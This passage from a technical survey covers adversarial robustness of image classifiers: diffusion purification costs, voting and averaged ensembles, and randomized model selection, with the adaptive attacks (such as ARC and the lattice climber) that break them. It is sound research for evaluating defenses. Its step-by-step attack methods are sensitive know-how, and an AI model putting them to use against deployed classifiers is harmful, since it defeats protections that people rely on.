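With purification, Nie and colleagues needed 10.56 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on an NVIDIA V100 data-center GPU, compared with 0.055 seconds without it. An ImageNet image took 17.14 seconds. Li and colleagues needed 4.42 seconds for the 100-step version on an RTX 3090 desktop GPU. A vote over 10 copies, run one after another, would take 44 seconds.

The attack also takes a lot of computation. With 100 denoising steps, Li and colleagues' attack runs the denoising network 400,000 times per picture. At 4.42 seconds each, its 4,000 purifications would take about five hours if run one at a time, not counting the backward passes. As with BaRT, though, the attacker only has to do this once per picture.

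A single denoising step cuts the defender's time to 0.06 seconds on the same desktop card. The defenses lose little robustness, with one-step DiffPure keeping 43.0% and one-step ADBM 45.7%. Using a single step also reduces the compute needed for the attack by a factor of about a hundred.

The 100-step version is too slow for interactive use on a phone, given that it takes seconds on much faster hardware. The one-step version might be fast enough for small pictures, but the purifier adds 104 million parameters, or about 208 megabytes at two bytes each. Phone classifiers often have only a few million parameters, so the purifier would be by far the larger network. An adversarially trained classifier needs no purifier at all, and against ℓ∞ attacks it is also more robust. (Diffusion models can also serve as denoisers in randomized smoothing, where they help to prove robustness, but this takes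 thousands of noisy copies per picture.)

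## Ensembles that vote or average

An ensemble that votes or averages works only if most of its members keep the right label when one of them fails, but changes that fool one diffusion purifier often fool others too.

Separately trained networks are often too alike for voting or averaging to be a good defense. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) explains that networks trained on the same pictures tend to rely on the same fragile patterns, which improve accuracy but mean nothing to a person. A change that disturbs those patterns in one network usually disturbs them in the others.

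### One attack on all the members

An attacker who holds all the weights doesn't need a change to carry over from one member to another. If the ensemble averages the class probabilities $F_1, \dots, F_K$ of its $K$ members, the attacker maximizes the loss of that average:

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\ L\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F_k(x+\delta),\, y\Big).$$

A vote has no usable gradient, because the count stays the same until some member switches its label. The attacker can add up the members' losses instead:

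$$\max_{\delta \in S}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} L\big(F_k(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

Either way, each step of PGD takes one backward pass per member.

This made-up example has three models and three pixels. A model's lead is its score for the right label minus its highest score for a wrong label. Each pixel column shows how much the lead changes when that pixel gets one level brighter. The attacker may change each pixel by at most one level.

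| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Lead at first | After attack on A | After joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Model B | −1 | +3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Model C | 0 | −1 | +3 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| Average | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.67 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

To fool A alone, the attacker darkens pixel 1 and brightens pixel 3. This raises the leads of B and C, so both the vote and the average stay correct. An attacker who targets the average darkens all three pixels and fools every model.

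A change aimed at one model can lower that model's lead by 4, but the joint change lowers each lead by only 2. If all the leads had been 3, the attacker could have fooled any single model but no two of them at once. Disagreement between models can therefore protect an ensemble even from an attacker who holds the weights, as long as the disagreement is large enough relative to the attacker's budget.

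In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) trained ten networks on CIFAR-10 and combined them into ordinary ensembles by mean or by median. Both ensembles were somewhat more robust than a single network at small perturbation budgets, but at 8/255 their accuracy under attack was about 0%.

### Combining weak defenses

A defender could also combine different defenses, hoping that each covers the gaps in the others. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three such combinations. They looked for the smallest change, measured by Euclidean length, that would fool each combination, and succeeded on every picture they tried.

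Feature squeezing classifies the original picture, a copy with fewer color levels and a smoothed copy, and rejects the picture if the three outputs differ too much. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, attackers needed an average change of 4.76 to evade the combined defense, compared with 3.86 for color reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, they needed a smaller change to evade the combined defense than to evade color reduction alone, 0.601 instead of 0.945.

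Another defense combined a general digit classifier with 20 specialists, each trained on only some of the digits. An attack by He and colleagues added up the losses of the general classifier and every specialist trained on the target digit, and made them all give the same wrong answer. This required changing the image by 2.50, 81% more than for a single classifier.

The last combination used three detectors of adversarial examples that different teams had designed separately, and rejected a picture if any of them flagged it. The change an attacker needed to make on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 for an unprotected network to 0.18, still far below the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The detectors shared many weaknesses. Changes computed against either of two of them also got past the third more than 90% of the time, so adding the third gave little extra protection.

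These are real increases, but He and colleagues point out that the changes remain very small. They conclude that combining weak defenses isn't enough to make a strong one.

### Training the members to differ

If separately trained networks are too alike, a developer can train them together and reward differences. The methods disagree about what should differ.

ADP makes the members' wrong answers differ. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, take each member's probabilities for the wrong labels, scale them to a vector of length 1, and put these vectors side by side in a matrix $M$. The diversity is

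$$\det(M^{\top} M),$$

which is 1 when the vectors are all perpendicular and 0 when two are identical. Training rewards a high value, along with a term that spreads the ensemble's leftover probability over the wrong labels. For a picture of a dog, one member might then give its remaining 30% to car, frog and ship, and another to plane, truck and cat. All members can still agree on "dog", so the ensemble loses no accuracy, but a change that pushes one of them toward "car" should push the others elsewhere.

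*EMPIR* (Sen, Raghunathan and Ravindran, 2020) takes a majority vote among one ordinary 32-bit network and two that store their weights and activations in 2 to 4 bits. Low-precision networks had seemed more robust in earlier tests, possibly because rounding absorbs small changes. But rounding also removes gradients, so those tests could have been misleading.

Another method gives each member a different task. It assigns every class a code of zeros and ones, trains each member to predict one digit of the code, and returns the class whose code is closest to the predicted digits.

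DVERGE targets the weaknesses themselves. Take a picture $x_s$ with label $y_s$ and an unrelated picture $x$. The developer looks for a slightly altered $x_s$ that produces nearly the same activations as $x$ in a hidden layer $h_i$ of member $i$:

$$z_i = \arg\min_{\|z - x_s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|h_i(z) - h_i(x)\|_2^2.$$

To a person, $z_i$ still looks like $x_s$, but member $i$ tends to label it as if it were $x$. The developer then trains all the other members to give $z_i$ the label $y_s$, and repeats this for each member in turn. With DVERGE, each member learns from attacks on the others, not on itself as in adversarial training, so it doesn't have to give up all its fragile patterns. It can keep any that the others don't share, which helps its ordinary accuracy.

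Yang and colleagues report that this almost eliminates transfer between members. But they designed it for attackers without the weights, and they add adversarial training when the attacker has them. They also found that earlier diversity methods, including one that pushed the members' gradients apart, were not very effective. TRS, a 2021 method, also trains members to have different gradients, but it keeps each member smooth as well, because the gradient at one point does not reliably predict how a function behaves nearby if the function changes abruptly.

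### Adaptive attacks on the trained ensembles

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* covers three of these methods. The budgets are ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10:

| Method | What differs between members | Originally reported | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | Probabilities of wrong labels | 48.4% at 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 |
| EMPIR | Numerical precision | 13.55% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 |
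| Error-correcting codes | The task | 57% at 0.031 | Under 5% at 0.031 |

The original PGD test of ADP took 10 steps, each a tenth of the budget. A pixel that starts at its original value can then use the full budget only if all ten steps go in the same direction. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, taking 250 steps lowered it to 10%, and using three random starts per picture lowered it to 7%. For the remaining pictures, Tramèr and colleagues started from a heavily altered picture that the ensemble already misclassified and moved back toward the original along the boundary between labels. Repeating this a few times lowered accuracy to 0%. The first attack had stopped too early, and ADP had not masked the gradients.

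EMPIR's original results were already weak under PGD. Sen and colleagues reported an average gain of 15.2 percentage points over a single network on CIFAR-10, but most of that gain was against the Carlini–Wagner attack. Under PGD the gain was less than 3 points. The new attack averaged the three networks' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD. Averaging doesn't exactly match a majority vote, which an attacker can defeat by fooling only two networks, but the attack still succeeded.

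The code-based ensemble had kept nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn any picture into uniform gray. No classifier can be right that often on identical gray images, so the attack must have been failing. It failed because a chain of logarithms and exponentials made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing these operations and attacking the members' raw outputs brought accuracy at a budget of 0.031 below 20%. Targeting each of the nine wrong labels, with five starting points per label, lowered accuracy further.

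### Ensemble everything everywhere

In their main defense, Fort and Lakshminarayanan build an ensemble from a single network. The idea comes partly from human vision, where the eye constantly makes small movements and sees most of a scene at low resolution.

The defense makes four versions of a 32 × 32 picture, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. It adds noise to each version, enlarges it to full size and adds noise again, with small random shifts and changes of contrast and color. The network then classifies the four versions together, stacked into one input with 12 color channels instead of 3.

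The second part takes predictions from inside the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a linear classifier on the activations of each layer and found that an attack on the final output has little effect on predictions from earlier layers. When an attack changes the output for a dog image to "car", the classifiers on the middle layers still predict "dog". Attacks on early layers likewise had little effect on late ones.

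A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts from each class the highest value that any layer now gives it. The result for each class is the median over the layers or, in the released code, the third-highest value. In this made-up example, an attacker has fooled only the late layer:

| | Dog | Cat | Car |
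|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Middle layer | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Late layer | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| Mean | 4.33 | 2.33 | 5.67 |
| CrossMax with median | 0 | −1 | −4 |

The mean gives "car" because one extreme score outweighs the other two layers. CrossMax gives "dog".

Three such networks, again combined by CrossMax, kept about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the version of AutoAttack for randomized models, at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, they kept 48%, about 5 points more than the best earlier model. Neither result used adversarial training, and adding a little raised the figures to 78% and 51%. Attacks on the network also produced changes that a person could recognize as features of the target class. This is a less usual kind of evidence for robustness, but such changes often occur with truly robust models.

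### The re-evaluation

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defense with the released code and found two sources of gradient masking. The first was randomness: the plotted loss surface around an image was full of spikes, and it became much smoother once they froze the random values. The second was CrossMax, which passes on one layer's score for each class and can switch layers as the attack proceeds. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this to hinder attackers, but it also makes the gradient unreliable.

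They also tested the original attack by retraining the network's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found one for only 60% of the pictures.

Their own attack replaces CrossMax with a plain average, runs PGD on that simpler model, and tests the resulting pictures on the real defense. Athalye and colleagues had found this kind of full substitution much weaker than BPDA against other defenses, but here it worked well. These are the accuracies on 100 pictures at 8/255, averaged over 10 runs:

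| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and samples, different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Accuracy therefore fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The 62% is below the published 72% because Fort and Lakshminarayanan hadn't released their larger models. They hadn't released the adversarially trained ones either, so the 78% figure has still been tested only with AutoAttack, which overstated the released version's robustness by 50 points. The gap was even larger in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024), where a randomized ensemble scored 90.8% under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

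The first version of the re-evaluation also had a serious error. Its attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image, so the changes could grow to ten times the allowed size. Fort found the bug, and Zhang and colleagues corrected the paper and merged it with another team's independent evaluation. They now save the altered images to disk and check them with a separate program.

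The corrected figures are above the roughly 0% of a plain ensemble, so the defense may add a little robustness, but adversarial training alone does far better. Zhang and colleagues note that ME-Net, another broken defense, had also shown the recognizable changes.

### Averaging shifted copies

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defense that needs no training and uses stochastic resonance, a technique from signal processing. An instrument that rounds to whole numbers always reads 2.3 as 2, but if the signal moves up and down a little, the average of many readings can come close to 2.3.

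The defense shifts the picture by up to $d$ pixels in each direction, which gives $N = (2d+1)^2$ copies, or 49 for $d = 3$. It runs each copy $g_i(x)$ through the network up to some inner layer $\phi$, shifts the resulting features back with an operation $A_i$, and averages them:

$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\big(\phi(g_i(x))\big).$$

The rest of the network runs once, on the average. If the attacker's change disturbed each copy independently, averaging would shrink the disturbance by a factor of $\sqrt N$, to 14% of its size with 49 copies. But Lao and colleagues measured average correlations of up to 0.41 between the disturbances under an attack that took all the shifts into account. With a correlation of 0.37, which is typical of their deeper layers, averaging 49 equally large disturbances would shrink them only to about 62% of their size.

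The main tests used an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The attacks were FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack. Under the worst attack for each picture, excluding AutoAttack, accuracy was 45.90% without the defense and 53.68% with it. Accuracy with the defense was 50.95% against an adaptive attacker who computed gradients through every shifted copy.

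There is no result for an adaptive version of AutoAttack. The ordinary version reduced the defense's accuracy to 49.78%, lower than any of the four adaptive attacks did, so those four can't have been the strongest attacks possible. The network alone had 44.11% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the demonstrated gain is at most 5.67 points, and an adaptive AutoAttack would probably reduce it further.

Lao and colleagues argue that the memory needed for an adaptive attack is a protection, since it rises from 346 megabytes to 10.6 gigabytes for one ImageNet-sized picture. Many desktop graphics cards have more memory than that. An attacker can also compute the average first, then go back through the copies one at a time and add up their gradients. This takes extra time but little memory, much like checkpointing for diffusion purifiers.

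### What voting costs on a device

An ensemble of three networks of equal size needs three times the storage and computation of one. A phone can run them one after another to save working memory, but then the user waits three times as long.

Low precision makes the extra members cheaper. By Sen and colleagues' formula, adding networks with 4-bit and 2-bit weights to a 32-bit one multiplies the storage by

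$$1 + \frac{4}{32} + \frac{2}{32} \approx 1.19.$$

They also kept the added time below 25%, assuming hardware that runs low-precision arithmetic faster. The saving is smaller if the main network is already compressed, as phone models often are. The same two members would add 75% to the storage of an 8-bit network.

"Ensemble everything everywhere" needs only one pass through one network, or three for the version with the highest scores. Its layer classifiers add little computation.

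Averaging shifted copies needs no additional weights but many more passes. Lao and colleagues found that using 49 copies of an ImageNet-sized picture raised memory use from 158 to 650 megabytes. The time per picture rose only from 0.095 to 0.158 seconds, because a desktop graphics card can process the copies in parallel. A phone can do much less in parallel, so the time it spends on the layers that process every copy would rise by closer to the full factor of 49. Running the copies through only the early layers reduces the computation, and on one standard network it also gave the best accuracy under attack.

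## Ensembles that pick one model at random

A vote among five models takes five runs per picture. A defender who stores the same five models and picks one at random for each picture needs only one run. A change that fools two of the five succeeds against the random pick 40% of the time. The same change would always fail against a vote, but a change that made three models give the same wrong label would always succeed.

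### Attack and defense as a game

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, gave the best-known theoretical argument for picking at random. For problems with two classes, they describe a zero-sum game in which the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker chooses a change for every possible input. The two choices form a Nash equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice, and the equilibrium is pure if neither side uses chance.

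The attacker in this game pays a price for acting:

$$\inf_{h}\ \sup_{\phi}\ \big[R(h,\phi) - \lambda\,\Omega(\phi)\big].$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, $\phi$ is the attacker's rule for changing inputs, and $R$ is the resulting error rate. The penalty $\Omega$ is either the share of inputs that the attacker changes or the average size of the changes, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets its weight. Without the penalty, a trivial equilibrium can arise in which the attacker pushes every input as far toward the boundary as the budget allows and the defender gains nothing by moving the boundary.

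If the attacker is penalized for each input it changes, it changes only those close enough to push across the boundary, and moves them just past it. Suppose class +1 lies to the right of the boundary and class −1 to the left. After the attack, the strip just right of the boundary holds only −1 inputs, and the strip just left of it holds only +1 inputs. The defender's best response is to swap the labels in both strips. The old changes then no longer cause errors, so the attacker needs new ones. Pinot and colleagues prove that this game has no pure equilibrium. Adversarial training therefore can't produce a perfect defense, because the attack it trained against is never the best attack on the finished model.

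### Mixing in the best response

Their second theorem shows that the defender can do better by choosing at random between two classifiers. Let $h_1$ be any deterministic classifier and $h_2$ the best response to the optimal attack on it, here the classifier with the swapped strips. The defender uses $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $h_2$ otherwise. If $\alpha$ is below 1 but above both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, the attacker's best result against the mixture is strictly worse than against $h_1$ alone.

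Suppose $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.9$. Against $h_1$ alone, moving an input across the boundary always causes an error, so the attacker gains 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 after the penalty for moving it. Against the mixture, the same move works only when $h_1$ is picked, so the gain falls to 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The mixture also makes inputs just outside the strips vulnerable, because the attacker can now move them into a strip where $h_2$ gives the wrong label. But that move works only 10% of the time, so its expected gain of 0.1 is less than the 0.2 penalty and the attacker has no reason to make it.

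If $\lambda$ is 0, no value of $\alpha$ meets the condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to an attacker who can change every picture without penalty. Robust accuracy is normally measured against this kind of attacker. Randomization can still help against such an attacker in some cases. In a toy example by Pinot and colleagues, the attacker could fool the best ordinary classifier on 8 points, an adversarially trained one on 7, and a 50/50 mixture on 6.5 on average.

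Most importantly, Pinot and colleagues assume that the attacker has to choose the change before the defender picks a model. They also assume that the attacker doesn't randomize, but this doesn't weaken the attacker, because choosing at random among several changes can't do better on average against a known mixture than using the best one. The theorem guarantees only some improvement, which may be tiny.

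### Boosted adversarial training

Pinot and colleagues based a training method, boosted adversarial training (BAT), on the theorem. The developer adversarially trains a first model, computes adversarial examples against it, and trains a second model on those examples in the ordinary way. In their main tests, the defense used the first model 80% of the time and the second 20%.

On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, the mixture kept 55% accuracy under attack, compared with 42% for one adversarially trained model. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 40% and 26%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by only two or three points. The method stores two models but runs only one per image, so it looked attractive for phones and other small devices.

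The test looked careful too. It ran PGD for 100 steps on the expected loss, and with only two models it could compute the average exactly instead of sampling. But the published numbers already give a reason for doubt. An attacker could ignore the second model and attack only the first. If the first model is as robust as the baseline, it keeps 42%. Even if the second model then got every picture right, expected accuracy would be at most

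$$0.8 \times 42\% + 0.2 \times 100\% = 53.6\%.$$

PGD on the averaged loss left 55%, so it did slightly worse than an attack on one model would have done.

### Why the averaged gradient misses

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, explained the failure using linear classifiers. Let classifier $i$ have weights $w_i$ and let the defender pick it with probability $\alpha_i$. For an input with label $y$, which is +1 or −1, the gradient of the expected loss is

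$$g = -y \sum_i \alpha_i c_i w_i,$$

where each $c_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the classifier's current score. This is also the gradient for a single classifier whose weights are a blend of the others. PGD is therefore attacking a classifier that may not be in the ensemble at all.

Suppose two linear classifiers have perpendicular boundaries, each 0.8 from the input, and the defender picks each half the time. The attacker's ℓ2 budget is 1, but fooling both classifiers would take a change of length $\sqrt{0.8^2+0.8^2} \approx 1.13$. The table uses the cross-entropy loss, with each classifier's score equal to the distance from its boundary.

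| Change | Moved toward boundary 1 | Moved toward boundary 2 | Average loss | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 100% |
| Averaged gradient | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 100% |
| Aimed at classifier 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 50% |

The averaged step fools neither classifier, while a step aimed at one of them halves the expected accuracy. More PGD steps wouldn't help, because PGD seeks a higher loss and the averaged change has a higher loss than the change that fools one classifier. Bringing both classifiers close to an error raises the loss, but accuracy falls only when one of them makes an error.

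This explains why a normally stronger form of PGD did worse against one BAT ensemble in Dbouk and Shanbhag's experiments. With random starts and ten restarts per picture, the measured accuracy rose from 61.10% to 62.95%. The restarts found changes to the pictures that produced a higher expected loss but fooled the models less often.

Perdomo and Singer warned in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) that attacking the average of several classifiers may be "arbitrarily ineffective". Training methods that make the models' gradients point in different directions worsen the problem. If the gradients nearly cancel, their average gives the attack no useful direction, and the ensemble looks robust when it isn't.

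### Attacking the models one at a time

Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC (Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers), takes the models in turn. For linear classifiers with two classes and a budget of $\varepsilon$, it works as follows:

1. Sort the models by how likely the defender is to pick them, most likely first. Start with no change, $\delta = 0$.
2. For the next model, compute the distance $\zeta$ from the original input to its boundary and the direction $g$ of the shortest path there.
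3. Add a multiple of that direction to the current change and rescale the result to the full budget:
$$\hat\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{\delta + \beta g}{\|\delta + \beta g\|}.$$
4. Keep the new change if expected accuracy under it is no higher than before. Otherwise go back to the old one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every model has had one turn.

The multiplier $\beta$ has to be large enough to overcome whatever the earlier changes did. If the boundary is within reach, ARC uses

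$$\beta = \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon - \zeta}\left|\frac{y\,w_i^{\top}\delta}{\|w_i\|} + \zeta\right| + \rho,$$

where $\rho$ is a small safety margin, 0.05 times the budget.

In the example with perpendicular boundaries, the first turn gives the change (1, 0), which fools classifier 1. On the second turn $\beta$ is 0.8/0.2 + 0.05 = 4.05, and rescaling (1, 4.05) to length 1 gives about (0.24, 0.97). This change fools classifier 2 but no longer fools classifier 1. Expected accuracy is 50% either way, so ARC keeps the new change.

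Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC is consistent for such classifiers, which means that if every model classifies an input correctly and some allowed change would lower expected accuracy, ARC finds such a change. The choice of $\beta$ ensures that ARC fools the first vulnerable model it reaches, and step 4 prevents later turns from undoing the gain. PGD on the averaged loss is not consistent, as the example shows. Consistency doesn't guarantee that ARC finds the most damaging change.

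Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the consistency proof no longer applies, and ARC approximates each network by a linear one near the current picture. For every wrong class, it estimates the distance to that class's boundary by dividing the right class's lead by the size of the lead's gradient. It then takes a small step toward the nearest boundary, projects the result back into the budget, and repeats these steps many times.

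### What was left of BAT

Dbouk and Shanbhag trained BAT ensembles of two models and chose the probabilities that gave the highest accuracy under averaged-gradient PGD. The best probability for the first model was always about 0.9. These are some of the results for ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255, or 4/255 on ImageNet:

| Network and data | One adversarially trained model | BAT under averaged-gradient PGD | BAT under ARC |
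|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| MobileNetV1, CIFAR-10 | 49.23% | 59.27% | 44.59% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.73% | 61.61% | 47.43% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

BAT seemed to score about 10 to 15 points higher than a single model, but under ARC it scored 4 to 5 points lower. The same reversal occurred across five network types, four datasets and both kinds of budget.

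The first row also shows why BAT was less accurate under attack than a single model. The single model in the table is the ensemble's first member, which is picked 90% of the time. If the second member were always wrong, the ensemble's accuracy would be 0.9 × 45.66% ≈ 41.1%, close to the 40.71% measured under the ARC attack. The second member therefore contributed almost nothing under attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that the best policy was to always use the first model.

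They also built an ensemble that picks at random from three networks trained with DVERGE, which trains ensemble members on each other's weaknesses. Each network was about 87% accurate on changes computed against another member, but failed completely on changes computed against itself. The ensemble's accuracy was 43.36% under averaged-gradient PGD and 14.88% under ARC. With three members, an accuracy of 14.88% means that more than half of the pictures were mislabeled by all three. Changes that fool several members at once must therefore be common, even though an attack on one member seldom finds them.

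### When a random pick helps

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, worked out exactly how much a random pick can gain. Call a model's risk its error rate under the best possible attack. For each picture, let $V$ be the total probability of the models that the attacker could fool individually, and $S$ the largest total probability that one change can fool. They call $V - S$ the matching penny gap, after a game in which each of two players secretly turns a coin to heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. Their result is

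$$\text{risk of the mixture} = \text{average risk of its members} - \text{average gap}.$$

An attacker who knew which model was picked would achieve the average risk of the members, so the gap is exactly how much the defender gains by hiding the pick. In the example with perpendicular boundaries, $V$ is 1, $S$ is 0.5, and the gap is 0.5. For BAT, hiding the pick gained nothing measurable, since accuracy is also roughly 41.1% against an attacker who knows it.

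A gap isn't enough to make the random pick worthwhile, because the defender could simply use the best member every time. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, settle the case of two models. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be their risks, and $P$ the share of pictures on which the attacker can fool either model but not both with one change. A random pick beats both models if and only if

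$$P > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|.$$

The best choice is then to pick each model with probability $\tfrac12$, which gives a risk of $\tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-P)$. If the two models have risks of 55% and 57% and $P$ is 10%, the random pick has a risk of 51%, 4 percentage points lower than that of the better model.

The theorem explains what went wrong with BAT. On ResNet-20, the first model's risk is about 54% and the second's is 100%, so $P$ would have to exceed 46% for the ensemble to beat the first model alone. More than five in six of the pictures on which the first model is vulnerable would need to have no single change that fools both models. The theorem also means a 90/10 split can never be the only optimum, so the split that BAT's developers found by searching probably came from the weak attack.

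For any number of models, sorted by risk from lowest to highest, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove

$$\min_k \frac{\eta_k}{k} \;\le\; \eta_{\text{random pick}} \;\le\; \eta_M.$$

Under the upper bound, a random pick is never worse than the ensemble's worst model, which averaging the models' outputs doesn't guarantee. The ensemble reaches the lower bound in the ideal case, where no change to an input fools two models at once. Five models with a risk of 58% each could then reach a risk of 11.6%, or about 88% robust accuracy.

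### BARRE

Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 method, BARRE, follows from these bounds, which call for members with similar risks and few shared weaknesses. The developer adversarially trains the first model and starts each later model as a copy of the previous one. The new model trains on adversarial examples computed against the whole random ensemble, including itself, which keeps it from becoming as fragile as BAT's second model. Every few rounds, the developer attacks the training images, counts each model's errors, and makes the models that fail most less likely to be picked.

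These are the robust accuracies under ARC on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with five models per ensemble, or four for ResNet-18:

| Network | One model | Random pick, models trained separately | Random pick, BARRE | Operations per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 41.99% | 45.77% | 47.35% | 81 million |
| MobileNetV1 | 46.22% | 49.57% | 49.91% | 312 million |
| ResNet-18 | 48.72% | 51.43% | 52.13% | 1.1 billion |

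BARRE gains 3 to 5 points over a single model and loses no accuracy on unaltered pictures. Most of the gain comes from picking among separately trained robust models, and BARRE's own training adds between 0.3 and 1.6 points. These results are far below the 88% that the lower bound would allow for five ResNet-20s, because many changes to a picture fool several members of the ensemble.

The case for using these ensembles on small hardware is stronger. An averaged ensemble of four ResNet-20s, from a method called MRBoost, reached 46.34% with 324 million operations. A four-member BARRE ensemble reached 46.44% with 81 million. The device still has to store all four models either way.

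### A stronger attack on the random pick

ARC can also miss a change that fools both classifiers. If the two perpendicular boundaries are 0.7 from the input instead of 0.8, the averaged change (0.71, 0.71) fools both, but ARC ends at about (0.39, 0.92) and fools only one.

Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) combine the two approaches in *Lattice Climber Attack*. Their attack keeps a pool of models it has fooled and tries to add one model at a time by finding a single change to the input that fools them all. For each model, the loss is the correct class's lead over the other classes, or zero once the model is wrong, so the attack gains nothing by making a fooled model more wrong. For linear classifiers with two classes, they prove that the attack ends with a set of fooled models to which no other model could be added.

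On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the random picks had these accuracies:

| Ensemble | Averaged-gradient PGD | ARC | Lattice climber |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 3 models | 0.4% | 5.2% | 1.8% |
| DVERGE, 3 models | 39.2% | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| Adversarially trained separately, 5 models | 47.2% | 49.2% | 42.7% |
| BARRE, 5 models | 50.6% | 49.9% | 46.1% |

The new attack was strongest on three of the four ensembles, although averaged-gradient PGD had ten times as many steps and five restarts. PGD did best on ADP, whose members share weaknesses. Because the strongest attack depends on the ensemble, an evaluator should run all three attacks.

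Gnecco Heredia and colleagues conclude that mixtures often only match a single model. BARRE's 46.1% is about the same as the 45.66% that Dbouk and Shanbhag reported in 2022 for one ResNet-20. This comparison slightly understates BARRE's benefit, because the single ResNet-20 in the BARRE experiments was less robust, at 41.99%. If the new attack lowered BARRE's 47.35% at 8/255 by the same 3.8 points, about 43.5% would remain, a gain of 1.5 points over that single model for five times the storage.

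Even these figures are upper bounds. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that finding the best attack on a mixture is NP-hard even for linear classifiers, meaning that no known method does it efficiently as the number of models grows. This doesn't protect a small ensemble, because an attacker can try to fool each combination of models in turn, and five models have only 31.

### Does the defender need chance?

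BAT's failure is consistent with the theorem behind it. The theorem assumes an exact best response to an exact optimal attack, and an attacker who is penalized for every change to the input. BAT trains an approximate response to PGD, and the attackers in the tests faced no penalty. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) extended the theory by showing that an equilibrium exists when both sides may randomize, but this result covers all possible classifiers and doesn't give developers a way to train two good networks.

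By contrast, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2023) prove that, with two classes and an attacker who faces no penalty, for every randomized classifier there is a deterministic one that is at least as robust. Suppose a defender tosses a fair coin to choose between two models that answer "safe" or "unsafe". The defender could instead use a fixed rule, either answering "unsafe" if at least one model does or answering "unsafe" only if both do. The risk of the coin toss is exactly the average of the risks of these two rules, so one of them must be at least as robust as the coin toss.

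With more models, the fixed rules are votes with different thresholds. A vote has to run all the models it counts, so a random pick can still be the cheaper choice on a small device. (A defender can also remove the randomness by fixing several draws in advance and taking a majority vote over them, as *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes.)

The proof fails for more than two classes. In a known toy example of that kind, a randomized classifier beats every deterministic one. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) studied such cases for discrete data in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* and concluded that randomization can matter a great deal. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so randomization could in theory help more there than anyone has measured.

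The two-class result also covers noise added to the input. For any classifier that adds noise once and returns the resulting label, some fixed rule is at least as robust. That rule returns a label when the share of noisy copies that receive it exceeds some threshold. With a threshold of one half, the rule is randomized smoothing.

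## Randomized smoothing and its certificate

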